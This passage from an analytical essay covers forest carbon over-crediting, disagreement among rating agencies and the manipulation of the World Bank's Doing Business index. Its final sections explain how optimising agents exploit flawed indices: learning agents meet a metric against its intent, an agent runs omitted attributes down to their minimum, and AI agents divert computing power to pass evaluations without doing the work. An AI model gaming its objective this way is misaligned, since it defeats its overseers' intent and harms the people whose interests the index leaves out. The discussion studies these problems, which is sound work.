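People in the carbon market have objected most strongly to the research on forests. One objection, which is partly valid, is that academic studies contradict one another. Two teams evaluated the same 26 forest projects, and the correlation between their estimates was only 0.4, lower than the average of 0.54 between ESG rating agencies, even though both teams were estimating the same physical quantity. The main difficulty, for researchers and developers alike, is choosing the control areas. But both teams found that the credits greatly overstated the benefits. One put the achievement ratio for the 26 projects at 10.5% and the other at 18.5%.

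Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations covering 44 projects and found that 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, but the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. In total, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Even the low end of that interval shows over-crediting, though the exact amount is very uncertain.

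Another objection is that researchers use global satellite maps, which may miss deforestation that a project's own, locally tailored maps would pick up. If so, forests without a project would look safer than they are. Swinfield and colleagues compared the two kinds of map for 36 projects and found no sign that the global maps miss more. The median rate of loss inside the projects was 0.26% a year on the global map and 0.17% on the developers' maps. The difference disappeared when they used a broader definition of forest and counted only long-term clearance. They couldn't repeat the test in the reference areas, because developers hadn't reported deforestation rates there.

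The most serious objection concerns local threats missing from the data, such as disputes over land ownership. If developers choose forests because they face such threats, the control areas will be safer than the project's forest would have been without the project, and researchers will underestimate what the project achieved. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. They compared it with accessibility, the strongest factor they could measure.

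The researchers had the necessary data for 23 projects, five of which had claimed less than the researchers estimated. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would raise the number of projects with no over-crediting to ten. A factor twice as strong would raise it to 15, and one three times as strong to 17. A hidden factor therefore can't explain the worst cases, but a strong enough one would mean that most of the projects were not over-credited. The team considers such a strong factor implausible because nobody has identified one.

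Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, evaluated 52 REDD+ projects in 12 countries by comparing each with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other areas that stands in for the forest without the project. Only 13.2% of the credits corresponded to forest that the projects had actually saved, as Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities* reports. The estimates for avoided deforestation now look like this:

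| Study | Year | Projects | Share of the claimed benefit that was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probst and colleagues | 2024 | 48 | 25% |
| Tang and colleagues | 2025 | 52 | 13% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 2026 | 44 | 9% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues | 2026 | 23 | 26% |

The four results are not independent, because the studies cover many of the same projects, the two from 2026 share several authors, and the 9% figure comes partly from Tang's data. Totals also depend heavily on a few large projects. Two of the 23 projects in the last row accounted for about half of that group's claims. In the 44-project study, the individual projects' over-crediting ratios averaged 4.1, compared with an overall ratio of 10.7.

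Over-credited projects can still be worth funding. Julia Jones, a co-author of both 2026 studies, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that bad credits "do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'". A company that buys 1,000 credits to offset 1,000 tonnes needs all of them to be real. A donor who wants to save forest only needs to know how much forest each pound saves, so a project that claimed ten times too many credits could still be a good choice. An AI agent that avoided every over-credited project might cut off funding for projects that were protecting forests.

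### Why rating agencies disagree about the same project

Since 2021, several companies have offered buyers a second opinion by rating individual projects. They sell their reports to prospective buyers, according to Trellis' *Top carbon credit rating agencies are often inconsistent and inaccurate, watchdog claims*, so they don't have the auditors' conflict of interest. But they don't always agree. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch paid for a comparison of four agencies, Wawrzynowicz, Krey and Samaniego's *Assessing and comparing carbon credit rating agencies* (2023), which includes these ratings:

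| Project | BeZero (AAA to D) | Calyx Global (A to E) | Sylvera (Tier 1 to Tier 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecomapua, Amazon | C | D | Tier 1 |
| Keo Seima, Cambodia | A | E | Tier 1, under review |
| Mai Ndombe, Democratic Republic of Congo | B | E | Tier 2, under review |

Sylvera put Ecomapua in its top tier, but BeZero and Calyx both gave it their second-lowest grade. The agencies' ratings were closer for three other projects, two of which got low ratings from every agency that rated them. Six projects are too few to show how often the agencies disagree.

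Wawrzynowicz and colleagues couldn't see the agencies' reasons for each rating, so they compared the agencies' general methods. One important difference is how far a low additionality score limits the overall rating. Calyx doesn't let the overall rating rise above the additionality score. BeZero lets a project with the lowest additionality score get as high as BB, the fifth-highest of its eight grades, although most such projects get a B or C.

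The strict cap fits the formula for the offset achievement ratio, where additionality multiplies everything else. If additionality is zero, the credits are worthless however safe the forest is from fire. Suppose a project scores 1 out of 10 for additionality, 8 for measurement and 9 for permanence. A plain average gives it 6, while the strict cap gives it 1. The argument for a softer limit is that agencies only estimate the risk that a project isn't additional, so a project rated as high risk may still be additional.

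However, this doesn't explain Ecomapua's ratings, because Sylvera also restricts projects with the lowest additionality score to one of its two lowest ratings. It must therefore have scored Ecomapua's additionality above the lowest level. Differences in what the agencies check are a more likely explanation. BeZero and Calyx had rigorous tests for whether two projects had received credits for the same tonnes and whether the buffer pool was large enough, and the comparison marked Sylvera down on both. But BeZero and Calyx also disagreed sharply about Keo Seima, so the agencies probably differ in their data and baseline models too, which the comparison didn't examine.

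Biodiversity and benefits to local people can't explain why the four agencies' ratings differ, because none of the agencies counted them in its headline rating. Calyx and Sylvera scored them separately, while BeZero and Renoster, the fourth agency, gave information about them without a score. MSCI, which also rates ESG performance, does count these co-benefits towards its headline rating, according to Forliance's *Carbon Credit Ratings*. MSCI's *Carbon Project Ratings* lists them as one of six criteria. A buyer who compares MSCI's rating with Sylvera's is therefore comparing a broader index with a narrower one. MSCI's headline rating is the wrong target if an operator wants an agent to maximise carbon savings alone.

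Nobody seems to have published a larger systematic comparison since the one in 2023. Broekhoff and colleagues say that the agencies generally identify the same problems despite their inconsistent scales, but they cite that 2023 comparison as evidence. The agencies still receive questions about the differences. Calyx Global (2026) explains that it scores additionality and over-crediting separately, so a high risk of either can lead to a low rating.

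*Carbon project developers wary of “unfair” scrutiny by raters* (Garside, 2023) reports a different complaint from developers, who object that agencies grade projects in a fragmented and retroactive way. This may well be unfair to a developer who followed the rules of the time. But a buyer needs to know whether the tonnes are real, and that doesn't depend on whether the developer followed the rules.

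### What the Integrity Council changed

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) grew out of a taskforce set up by an association of global banks. In 2023 it published the Core Carbon Principles, a minimum standard for crediting programmes and their methodologies. Credits that meet the standard can carry a label, which gives buyers a common threshold. Broekhoff and colleagues report that programmes have revised methodologies where the Council asked for improvements. Broekhoff advises both the Council and Calyx under paid contracts with his employer.

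ICVCM presents its own evidence in *Core Carbon Principles and Carbon Credit Ratings*. In 2026, Sylvera rated 76% of labelled projects BBB or above, compared with 13% of other projects. Since mid-2024, labelled credits have cost an average of 19% more than the market as a whole. Buyers' use of credits from approved methodologies more than doubled in 2025, while their use of credits from rejected methodologies fell significantly.

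These figures show that buyers have responded to the label, but they are weaker evidence that projects have improved. The Council says labelled projects had higher ratings in every year from 2021, which was before the label existed, so the label has at least partly gone to projects that were already better. About a quarter of labelled projects are still rated below BBB. Approving a methodology can't prevent this, since developers can apply the same methodology well or badly. Neither the price premium, which reflects what buyers believe about the credits, nor the ratings, which are also estimates, measures how many tonnes the labelled projects have saved.

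To find that out, someone would have to compare labelled projects with control areas after the fact, as researchers did for the first REDD+ projects. Brookings wants governments to support systematic checks of this kind. Swinfield and colleagues argue that forest projects should receive credits only on the basis of such comparisons. They welcome newer rules that take the assessment away from interested parties and give developers less choice of method, but consider the rules insufficient.

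Waiting for the results would replace a forecast of deforestation with observations from similar forests over the same years. The baseline would still be unobservable, and two competent teams could reach different answers for the same project, so a crediting programme would have to settle the method in advance. Developers would also have to pay for forest guards for years without knowing how many credits they would get. If deforestation fell across the region in the meantime, they might get almost none.

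## How methods are contested and manipulated

Developers of the first forest projects could choose the baseline that determined how many credits they earned. Other people with a stake in an index have similar opportunities. Index makers can change the data or the rules, the parties being scored can manipulate the indicator or try to influence the people who set it, and users can pick whichever index suits them.

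Much of the dispute over index methods is legitimate. A government that thinks an index undervalues public services is entitled to argue for a different method. Someone manipulates an index when they choose the data or the method to get a particular result and conceal that reason.

### The altered Doing Business rankings

The best-documented case of manipulation by an index maker is the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a local firm. By 2019 it covered 190 countries with 41 indicators. Lawyers, accountants and other experts in each country answered questions about a hypothetical company, such as how long it would take to register. *Doing Business*, an external review (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), reports that the Bank cited the index as a basis for $15.5 billion of lending.

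In 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how staff came to alter data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. Its lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) presents their findings.

In autumn 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its member countries, including China, over an increase in its capital. China had ranked 78th in the previous edition, and its officials had complained for months that the index ignored their reforms. The new draft put China 85th. Its score had risen, but the scores of countries close to it had risen more. On 16 October the team approved this version for printing. Over the next three days senior staff considered several alternatives:

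| Option | China's rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the data as calculated | 85 | The head of the research department recommended this after the next two options failed |
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 | Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, rejected it for political reasons |
| Count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | Higher than 85 | Dropped, because other countries with two cities would rise too |
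| Change three of China's data points | 78 | Published |

The three data points concerned starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes. A manager told the lawyers that a small group had looked for data that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with little effect on the rest of the report. One data point they chose was the score for a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so a higher score was defensible, and no other country had the same law. Together the changes raised China's score by nearly one point out of 100, which moved it up seven places in the ranking.

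In the 2020 edition, Jordan was at first the most improved country. Simeon Djankov, who had advised Georgieva in 2017 and now ran the research department, sent an employee to check Jordan's reforms. When the reforms proved genuine, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score until it overtook Jordan. Djankov also had the team leave out three reforms in Azerbaijan. The Bank later corrected the results. According to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*, China returned to 85th, Saudi Arabia lost its place as top improver, and Azerbaijan joined the ten most improved countries.

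Those named dispute their part in this. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said in a statement released by the IMF (2021) that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. She denied asking Djankov to get involved in the 2018 edition. Djankov said he had no role in revising it and didn't remember an email in which he praised the changes and approved publication. He defended the decision on Azerbaijan as correct. Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president in 2017, said his staff may have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it. The lawyers found no proof that he had ordered illegitimate changes.

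The lawyers believed the staff's account of Djankov's involvement because emails and building-entry records supported it. The IMF's board held its own review, which "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role, according to *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021). The board kept her in post. The Bank's own reviews confirmed the alterations, but who ordered the changes for China remains in dispute.

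The Bank discontinued the index in September 2021. Alfaro and colleagues had just advised it to keep collecting the data, with major changes to the method, but to drop the overall score and the ranking. They thought the weights were arbitrary and the ranking encouraged interference.

### Chile and India

An earlier dispute over the same index was quite different. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that political motives might have tainted the rankings, and apologised to Chile. Chile's rank had fallen under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet, recovered under her conservative successor and fallen again when she returned to office. Four days later Romer wrote that he had seen no sign of manipulation, and he resigned that month.

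Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, recalculated the rankings from 2006 to 2018 using the same indicators and countries throughout. Most of Chile's rise and fall disappeared. Romer's *Doing Business* also recalculates the rankings with a constant method and finds smaller changes in rank. Changes in method therefore explain most of Chile's movement, but the recalculations don't show why the Bank changed its method.

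The Bank commissioned an audit of the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators*, traced Chile's scores back to the original questionnaires and found no manipulation. They also measured the effect of each change of method, using years for which the Bank had published scores under both the old and the new rules. These are some of the results, in points out of 100:

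| Edition and topic | Effect on Chile | Effect on the average country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, resolving insolvency | +15.5 | +4.2 | +11.3 |
| 2015, getting credit | −18.8 | −11.9 | −6.9 |
| 2015, protecting minority investors | −6.7 | −1.3 | −5.4 |
| 2017, paying taxes | −6.5 | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| 2015, overall score | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| 2016, overall score | −1.0 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
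| 2017, overall score | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Seven of the eleven changes hurt Chile more than the average country, and four hurt it less or helped it. Over the three editions, Chile lost only 0.4 points relative to the average. A plot against Bachelet would probably have produced a more consistent pattern. It would hardly have included the insolvency change, which had the largest relative effect of the eleven and raised Chile's score by 11.3 points more than the average country's.

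Small changes in score can cause large changes in rank because many countries have similar scores. But a commentary published by the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, describes the largest difference in Romer's recalculation, around ten places, as minor. By comparison, it says, the margin of error in the Bank's governance indicators can span 20 to 40 places for a middle-ranking country.

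India gained more from the same instability, rising from 130th to 100th in the 2018 edition. Prime Minister Narendra Modi used the result to advertise his reforms. The Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise* (2018) reports that India rose only five places with the scoring held constant. Most of the difference seems to have come from adding new countries to the index, combined with the bunching of scores.

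The Bank's Shanta Devarajan replied on the Center for Global Development's website that the new indicators followed a 2013 review and wide consultation, and that the Bank discouraged comparisons of ranks over time. Sandefur accepted that the changes were purposeful improvements and that India had made real reforms. But he and Wadhwa had pointed out that the Bank's staff could see how a new method affected each country before adopting it. If an innocent change had put Chile first, they argued, the team would surely have rechecked it. Index makers who recheck surprising results will tend to keep methods that produce the results they expect, even if nobody intends to favour anyone.

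### Rewriting old scores

Some index makers also change scores they have already published. In 2020 the ESG rating agency Refinitiv changed its method and applied the new one to past years. *ESG Ratings* (Larcker, Pomorski and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2021 study by Berg, Fabisik and Sautner that compared the original scores with the rewritten ones. The median score was 18% lower after the rewrite. Environmental scores shifted by 44% and social scores by 16%.

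The rewrite also made ESG scores appear to predict stock returns. Companies with high scores went on to have better returns than others in the new data, but not in the original data. Berg and his co-authors found that the rewriting was ongoing.

Larcker and colleagues attribute such revisions to agencies' efforts to improve their data. If an agency later gets a better figure for a company's 2015 emissions, it has good reason to correct the 2015 score, and the corrected score is a better guide to how the company behaved that year. But investors in 2015 didn't have the correction, so a test of whether they could have profited from the ratings has to use the scores they saw. Hindsight can also affect the revisions if an agency changes its method after learning which companies did well.

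As Larcker and colleagues describe it, the study doesn't show that Refinitiv wanted to create a link between its scores and returns. Whatever the intent, a trading agent trained on the rewritten history would learn to expect a reward for buying highly rated shares, even though no investor had been able to earn that reward. Its developers could avoid this by training it on copies of the scores as they stood at each date, if anyone has kept them. Sandefur and Wadhwa similarly had to copy old Doing Business rankings from the original reports, because the World Bank had removed them from its historical data on the grounds that they weren't comparable.

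### How the parties being scored respond

At best, a low score leads to real improvement. India's gain of five places is a rough measure of such improvement, though a rank also depends on what other countries do. Jordan's reforms are another example, since they held up when inspected by someone looking for faults.

Both cases, however, concern rules on paper, because Doing Business scored countries on what would happen to a firm that obeyed every regulation. Sandefur and Wadhwa report that a better score did not reliably predict any change in what businesses reported in the Bank's own surveys. The World Bank economists Miriam Bruhn and David McKenzie reviewed a decade of reforms that made it easier and cheaper for very small firms to register. Alfaro and colleagues quote them as finding that most of the reforms led to "only a modest increase in the number of formal firms", if any. A government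 could therefore earn points for faster registration without drawing many more firms into the formal economy.

Some organisations deliberately raise an indicator without improving what it is meant to measure. The clearest measured case is that of two Russian factories that increased their output of waste gas when destroying it began to earn more carbon credits. For ESG ratings, the incentive is easier to document than the behaviour. Locklear (2025), in *When Performance Measures Backfire*, reports that the share of FTSE-listed companies with ESG targets in executive pay rose from 45% in 2019 to 86% in 2021. Locklear expects these companies to put the easiest targets first, but her argument relies on evidence from other fields. For example, some schools gave pupils a preliminary test designed to produce low marks, so that the real test would show a large gain. Carbon developers can inflate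 their results in the same way by exaggerating the baseline against which their projects are measured.

The third response is to lobby for a different method, which can raise a country's rank without any reform. Adding Hong Kong's data, for example, would have moved China from 85th to 70th. The idea came up in a meeting with Kim's aides. Machen and colleagues stress that they don't accuse Chinese officials of anything improper, and they say governments often took a legitimate interest in their rank. Nobody seems to have measured how much this kind of lobbying usually changes a score.

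Some governments reportedly pressured the experts who answered the questionnaires. Bank staff told Alfaro and colleagues that they believed officials in several countries had instructed experts how to respond, though none of these cases is public. The index was vulnerable to this because it often relied on only one or two experts per topic in a country, and some of those experts let the Bank publish their names.

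The World Bank itself sold advice to governments on how to raise their scores, and its clients included China and Saudi Arabia. Such advice can lead to useful reforms, but a higher score also made the advice look effective, which gave the Bank a financial interest in the result.

### Choosing the rater that suits

Investors pay for ESG ratings, so companies can't reward a lenient rating agency with their business, but they can choose which rating to quote. Locklear suggests that companies may shop around in this way but doesn't measure how many do.

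A company can look better by quoting only its most favourable rating. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and every pair of agencies has a correlation of 0.54, the average that Berg and colleagues found. Quoting the better of two ratings then raises a company's quoted score by 0.38 standard deviations on average. Quoting the best of six raises it by 0.86, enough for an average company to appear better than about 80% of the companies rated by any one agency.

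Investment funds can also improve their ratings by changing what they hold. When Morningstar, a company that rates funds, began publishing sustainability ratings, investors moved money into highly rated funds and out of low-rated ones. According to Rudkin's *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026), a 2024 study by Gantchev and co-authors found that fund managers then altered their holdings to improve their ratings, and that these trades reduced financial performance. Rudkin also cites a 2026 study by Choi and co-authors, which found that ESG funds became more likely to pick companies whose ratings had risen for purely mechanical reasons, without any change in the companies' activities.

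Rudkin's own contribution is a mathematical model of funds that face two rating agencies. A fund can put effort into changes that both agencies reward (x) or into changes that one rewards and the other penalises (r). Its two scores are

S₁ = γx + δr and S₂ = γx − δr, with γ = √(1 − Δ/2) and δ = √(Δ/2)

Δ measures how much the agencies' methods disagree, from 0 for identical methods to 2 for opposite ones. When Δ is 0.2, a unit of shared effort raises both scores by 0.95, while a unit of targeted effort raises the favoured score by only 0.32. When Δ is 1, each kind of effort raises the favoured score by 0.71. Funds therefore target a single agency more as disagreement grows. In the model's main case, they also do less of what both agencies reward, and both agencies give them lower scores.

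The model does not assume that either agency's method is correct, so an improvement that both agencies reward helps the world only if they reward the right things. Disagreement also has a benefit in the model, because it lets investors with different priorities find funds that suit them. Other theoretical work suggests that having several raters can limit gaming.

### Letting each party choose its own weights

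A user who picks the most flattering index is partly picking the most flattering weights. "Benefit of the doubt" weighting, a form of data envelopment analysis, turns this into a formal method by giving each party the weights that maximise its own score. The argument for it is that when people cannot agree on weights, a low score under someone else's weights may only reflect different priorities.

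For programme c, the index maker solves this problem:

Maximise Bᶜ = Σ wᵢxᵢᶜ

subject to Σ wᵢxᵢᵏ ≤ 1 for every programme k, and wᵢ ≥ 0 for every attribute i

Here xᵢᶜ is the score of programme c on attribute i. The weights needn't add up to 1. Instead, the first condition limits them so that no programme, including c, scores more than 1 under the weights chosen for c. A result of 1 means that some set of weights puts c first or ties it for first.

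With a weight of 1/9 on health and zero elsewhere, Clinic scores 9 × 1/9 = 1, while School scores 0.33 and Forest 0.22. School can likewise score 1 with all the weight on education, and Forest with all of it on carbon. A fourth programme, Leaflets, which scores 3 on every attribute, can't reach 1. Its best weights are 1/13 on each attribute, which give the other three programmes exactly 1 and Leaflets only 9/13, or 0.69.

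The table compares this with ordinary weighted averages, where the weights add up to 1.

| Programme | Least favourable weights | Equal weights | Most favourable weights | Most favourable, each weight from 0.2 to 0.5 | Benefit of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 4.33 | 9 | 5.6 | 1 |
| School | 2 | 4.33 | 8 | 5.3 | 1 |
| Forest | 2 | 4.33 | 9 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Leaflets | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.69 |

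Changing only the weights can move Clinic's score anywhere between 1 and 9. Limiting each weight to between 0.2 and 0.5 reduces its best score to 5.6, but someone then has to defend those limits, which restarts the argument over weights in a milder form.

Unrestricted benefit of the doubt does little to help an agent choose between the first three programmes, since it gives them all the same score. It also doesn't penalise neglect, as Clinic's education and carbon scores could fall to zero and it would still get 1. The method is more useful for ruling programmes out. Whatever weights anyone chooses, Leaflets gets at most 69% of the best programme's score. Its backers therefore can't justify ranking it first by weighting health, education and carbon differently. They would have to dispute the scores, the choice of attributes or the rule for combining them.

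### Telling disagreement from manipulation

Some disputes over an index are about values, so better data can't settle them. The World Bank's Doing Business index originally counted the burden of regulation on a firm and mostly ignored the benefits to anyone else. Unlike needless paperwork, a minimum wage or a corporate tax benefits other people while costing the firm money. Over the years the Bank dropped its indicator of employment rules from the ranking, stopped rewarding the very lowest tax rates and added measures of building safety. Each change moved some countries up and others down. The Bank made these changes openly, so critics could debate their merits.

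A change to an index can be defensible on its merits and still be manipulative. The higher score for China's law on secured loans was defensible. So was another late change in the 2020 edition, to how the index scored protection for minority investors. The Bank's managers later called it technically sound and said the team had applied it consistently to all countries. But the team normally consulted member countries first and introduced such changes in a later edition. Djankov brought this one forward after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He maintained that it made the report more accurate, but admitted that he may have been wrong not to inform countries first.

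Manipulation usually shows in how someone arrived at a change. An index maker who wants a better method will normally accept its effects on everyone. In 2017 the Bank's staff dropped the two-city rule because it would have helped China's competitors too, and then looked for data that would affect China alone. This is much stronger evidence of manipulation than the size of the change, which was smaller than many of Chile's changes.

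Written records can also reveal manipulation. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, examined 112 changes that the team had made over three editions after circulating the draft for comment. The nine changes without an adequate written explanation were the same nine that staff had reported as irregular. Signatures were less informative, as five of the nine had gone through the team's full three-stage review. However, the auditors already knew which changes were suspect, because staff had reported them before the audit. Checking for written explanations could also miss manipulation if someone had recorded a plausible reason for the change.

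A lack of complaints is weak evidence that data haven't been manipulated. Of the 15 team members the auditors interviewed, nine said they had been under pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done so. They didn't report it to the department's management until June 2020, more than two and a half years after the changes to China's data and two months after Djankov had left. Morck and Shou, whose audit came out in between, described tampering with a single country's data as "exceedingly improbable" because of the Bank's thorough reviews, but staff had already done it in an edition the audit didn't cover.

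Outsiders can check an index if its maker publishes the data. When the Center for Global Development posted its analysis of India, a reader ran the code and found a mistake, and the estimated rise changed from seven places to five. Outsiders could not do this with Doing Business, because the Bank never released the experts' individual answers. Alfaro and colleagues wanted the Bank to publish those answers without names, along with the code that turned them into scores. That would have made it easier to notice a Chinese figure that no expert had given, but it might not have exposed the change to the score for secured loans, where the experts disagreed.

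## What happens when a flawed index is optimised hard

People who manipulate an index usually know what they are doing, but an AI agent can exploit the same flaws without intending to cheat, because it searches for whatever scores highest. Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement between ESG ratings to weights, scope and measurement. An index that serves as an agent's goal can likewise have the wrong weights, leave out attributes or contain errors in its scores. The damage depends on which options the agent has and how hard it optimises.

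### Wrong weights

Suppose an agent can reach any combination of attributes inside a ball of radius 1, whose centre stands for doing nothing. The agent's weights w point in some direction from the centre, and the agent gets the highest index by going as far as it can in that direction. If the true weights w* point in a direction at angle θ to w, the share of the attainable welfare that it achieves is

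cos θ = Σ w*ᵢwᵢ ÷ (|w*| × |w|)

where |w| is the length of w, the square root of Σ wᵢ². An error of 10 degrees costs 1.5% of the attainable welfare, 30 degrees costs 13% and 60 degrees costs half. Small errors are cheap because the surface of the ball is almost level around the best point, so a small step to one side loses very little.

Real budgets can behave like this. Suppose three programmes each improve one attribute, and the improvement grows with the square root of the money spent. The combinations of improvements that a fixed budget can buy then form part of a sphere. An agent that gives the attributes weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 spends 47% of the budget on the first programme and 26% on each of the others. If the true weights are equal, it should have spent a third on each, but the mistake reduces welfare by only 1% of the attainable maximum.

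The loss can be larger when the agent has to choose one programme, or when each extra pound does as much good as the last, so there is no reason to split the money. Suppose the true weights are 0.4 for health and 0.3 for each of the other attributes, but the operator has swapped the weights for health and carbon. The two sets of weights are 14 degrees apart, which would mean a 3% loss on the ball. With Clinic, School and Forest, the agent moves the whole budget from Clinic to Forest. By the true weights Forest is worth 4.1 and Clinic 4.8, so the loss is 15%.

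There is still a limit to the loss. The agent chose Forest because the index put it at least level with Clinic, so the true gap between them can't exceed

Σ (w*ᵢ − wᵢ)(cᵢ − fᵢ)

where cᵢ and fᵢ are the scores of Clinic and Forest. Here that comes to 1.5 points, and the actual loss is 0.7. If the operator halves the error in the weights, this limit also halves, whereas on the ball halving the angle cuts the loss to about a quarter. The limit applies to total welfare, however. The clinic's patients lose everything the programme would have given them, even when the two programmes are almost equally good.

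### An index met against its intent

Weights can do more damage when the agent can push one attribute very far. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes an index that regulators could use to decide how much automation an economy can bear. It multiplies three components:

HUF = A × W × E

A is agency, which depends on whether people have jobs, time and an adequate income. W is well-being, measured by time for family and rest. E is economic stability, which combines output per person, inequality and employment. Kandasamy multiplied the components so that none could make up for the collapse of another.

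Kandasamy then simulated an economy with three AI agents representing government, industry and the population. One set of agents followed formulas for the best level of automation, and another learned by trial and error, with the index as their reward. In the version modelled on the United States, the agents that followed the formulas reached an index of about 1.05 to 1.15. The learning agents reached 1.4 to 1.7 by automating 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour working week. Well-being rose to between 2.0 and 2.4 because people had so much free time, while agency fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 because wages had dropped below the living wage.

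The learning agents scored higher on the index. Kandasamy concludes that such outcomes "satisfy the metric while violating its normative intent", and wants regulators to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately. Multiplying the components didn't prevent the problem, because a high value for one can still make up for a low value for another unless the low value is zero. With agency at 0.7, well-being at 2.2 and stability at 1, the index is 1.54, so the extra free time more than makes up for the lost income. The simulated economy is highly simplified, and the results don't forecast what automation will do. But they do show that the index allowed a trade-off that Kandasamy, who designed it, found unacceptable, and that this came to light only when a learning agent optimised it.

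### Missing attributes

On the ball, an agent whose weights are all positive never leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. That is no longer true when the index omits an attribute and the agent can run it down to pay for something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this for a person who cares about L attributes and gives an agent an objective that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

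- the person is better off whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same;
- resources are limited, and every attribute uses some, so that lowering one attribute always frees resources for another;
- each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall;
- the objective rises with every attribute it mentions, and the agent pushes it as high as it will go.

If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts. This would raise the objective, so the agent could not have settled.

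Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

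| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Welfare rises at first because the designers had neglected revenue and engagement. It then falls back to where it started, and the last 1% of improvement in the objective reduces welfare by 12%. Choosing a different pair of attributes wouldn't have prevented this, since welfare ends at 14.14 for every pair.

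A minimum of zero limits the damage here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the agent will eventually drive welfare below any given level if pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to something impossible or very bad, and if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are typically enough to meet the first condition, because each further gain in a favoured attribute is worth less and requires giving up more of the others.

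The assumption about resources is the most open to challenge, because some attributes help each other. Sick children learn badly, so an agent that maximises schooling has a reason to keep them healthy even if its index omits health. Other attributes do compete for resources. For example, some ESG agencies don't score taxes, so a company run to maximise one of their ratings could avoid tax and spend the savings on what the agency scores.

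Markets might limit how much AI agents divert resources from useful work. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents pursue both profit and an apparent achievement, such as passing an evaluation without doing the work. When agents divert computing power to the evaluation, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. This makes the remaining useful work more profitable, which discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that reduces every firm's income without affecting the agents' evaluation scores, which weakens the restraint. The same economy can therefore end up with little diversion or a lot. An agent that distributes charitable grants earns no profit from useful work, so it wouldn't face even this restraint.

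### Errors in the scores

An agent that picks the highest score among many options also picks favourable errors. Write each option's score as its real value plus an error:

S = V + e

If V and e are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero, the expected real value of an option with score s is

s × Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(e))

If real value and the index's error have equal variances, an option that scores s has an expected real value of s/2. On average, half of the winner's score is therefore real value, however many options the agent searched. The agent still does fairly well, because the winner's expected real value is 71% of what the agent could expect if it saw the real values directly.

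In the ESG data, real value and error appear to have roughly equal variances. If two agencies' ratings consist of the same real value plus independent errors of equal size, the correlation between them equals the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real value. The average correlation of 0.54 would then mean that, on average, 54% of a company's lead over the mean rating is real. If the agencies make some of the same mistakes, the real share is smaller.

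An agent that maximises a flawed index is especially likely to choose options that assessors measure badly. Suppose it chooses among equal numbers of well-measured and badly measured programmes. Real value has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, while measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 in the well-measured group and 2 in the badly measured group. Of the programmes that score above 4, 94% are badly measured, and real value accounts for only a fifth of the score of these badly measured programmes on average.

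In the cases so far, searching harder has always helped, though by less than the increase in scores. This depends on the errors being light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. An extraordinarily high score is then most likely due to one huge error.

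The table compares an index with normally distributed errors to one that is perfectly accurate except for one score in 10,000. Those rare scores contain mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point, so large and so varied in size that the option with the largest mistake always scores highest. Real value has a standard deviation of 1.

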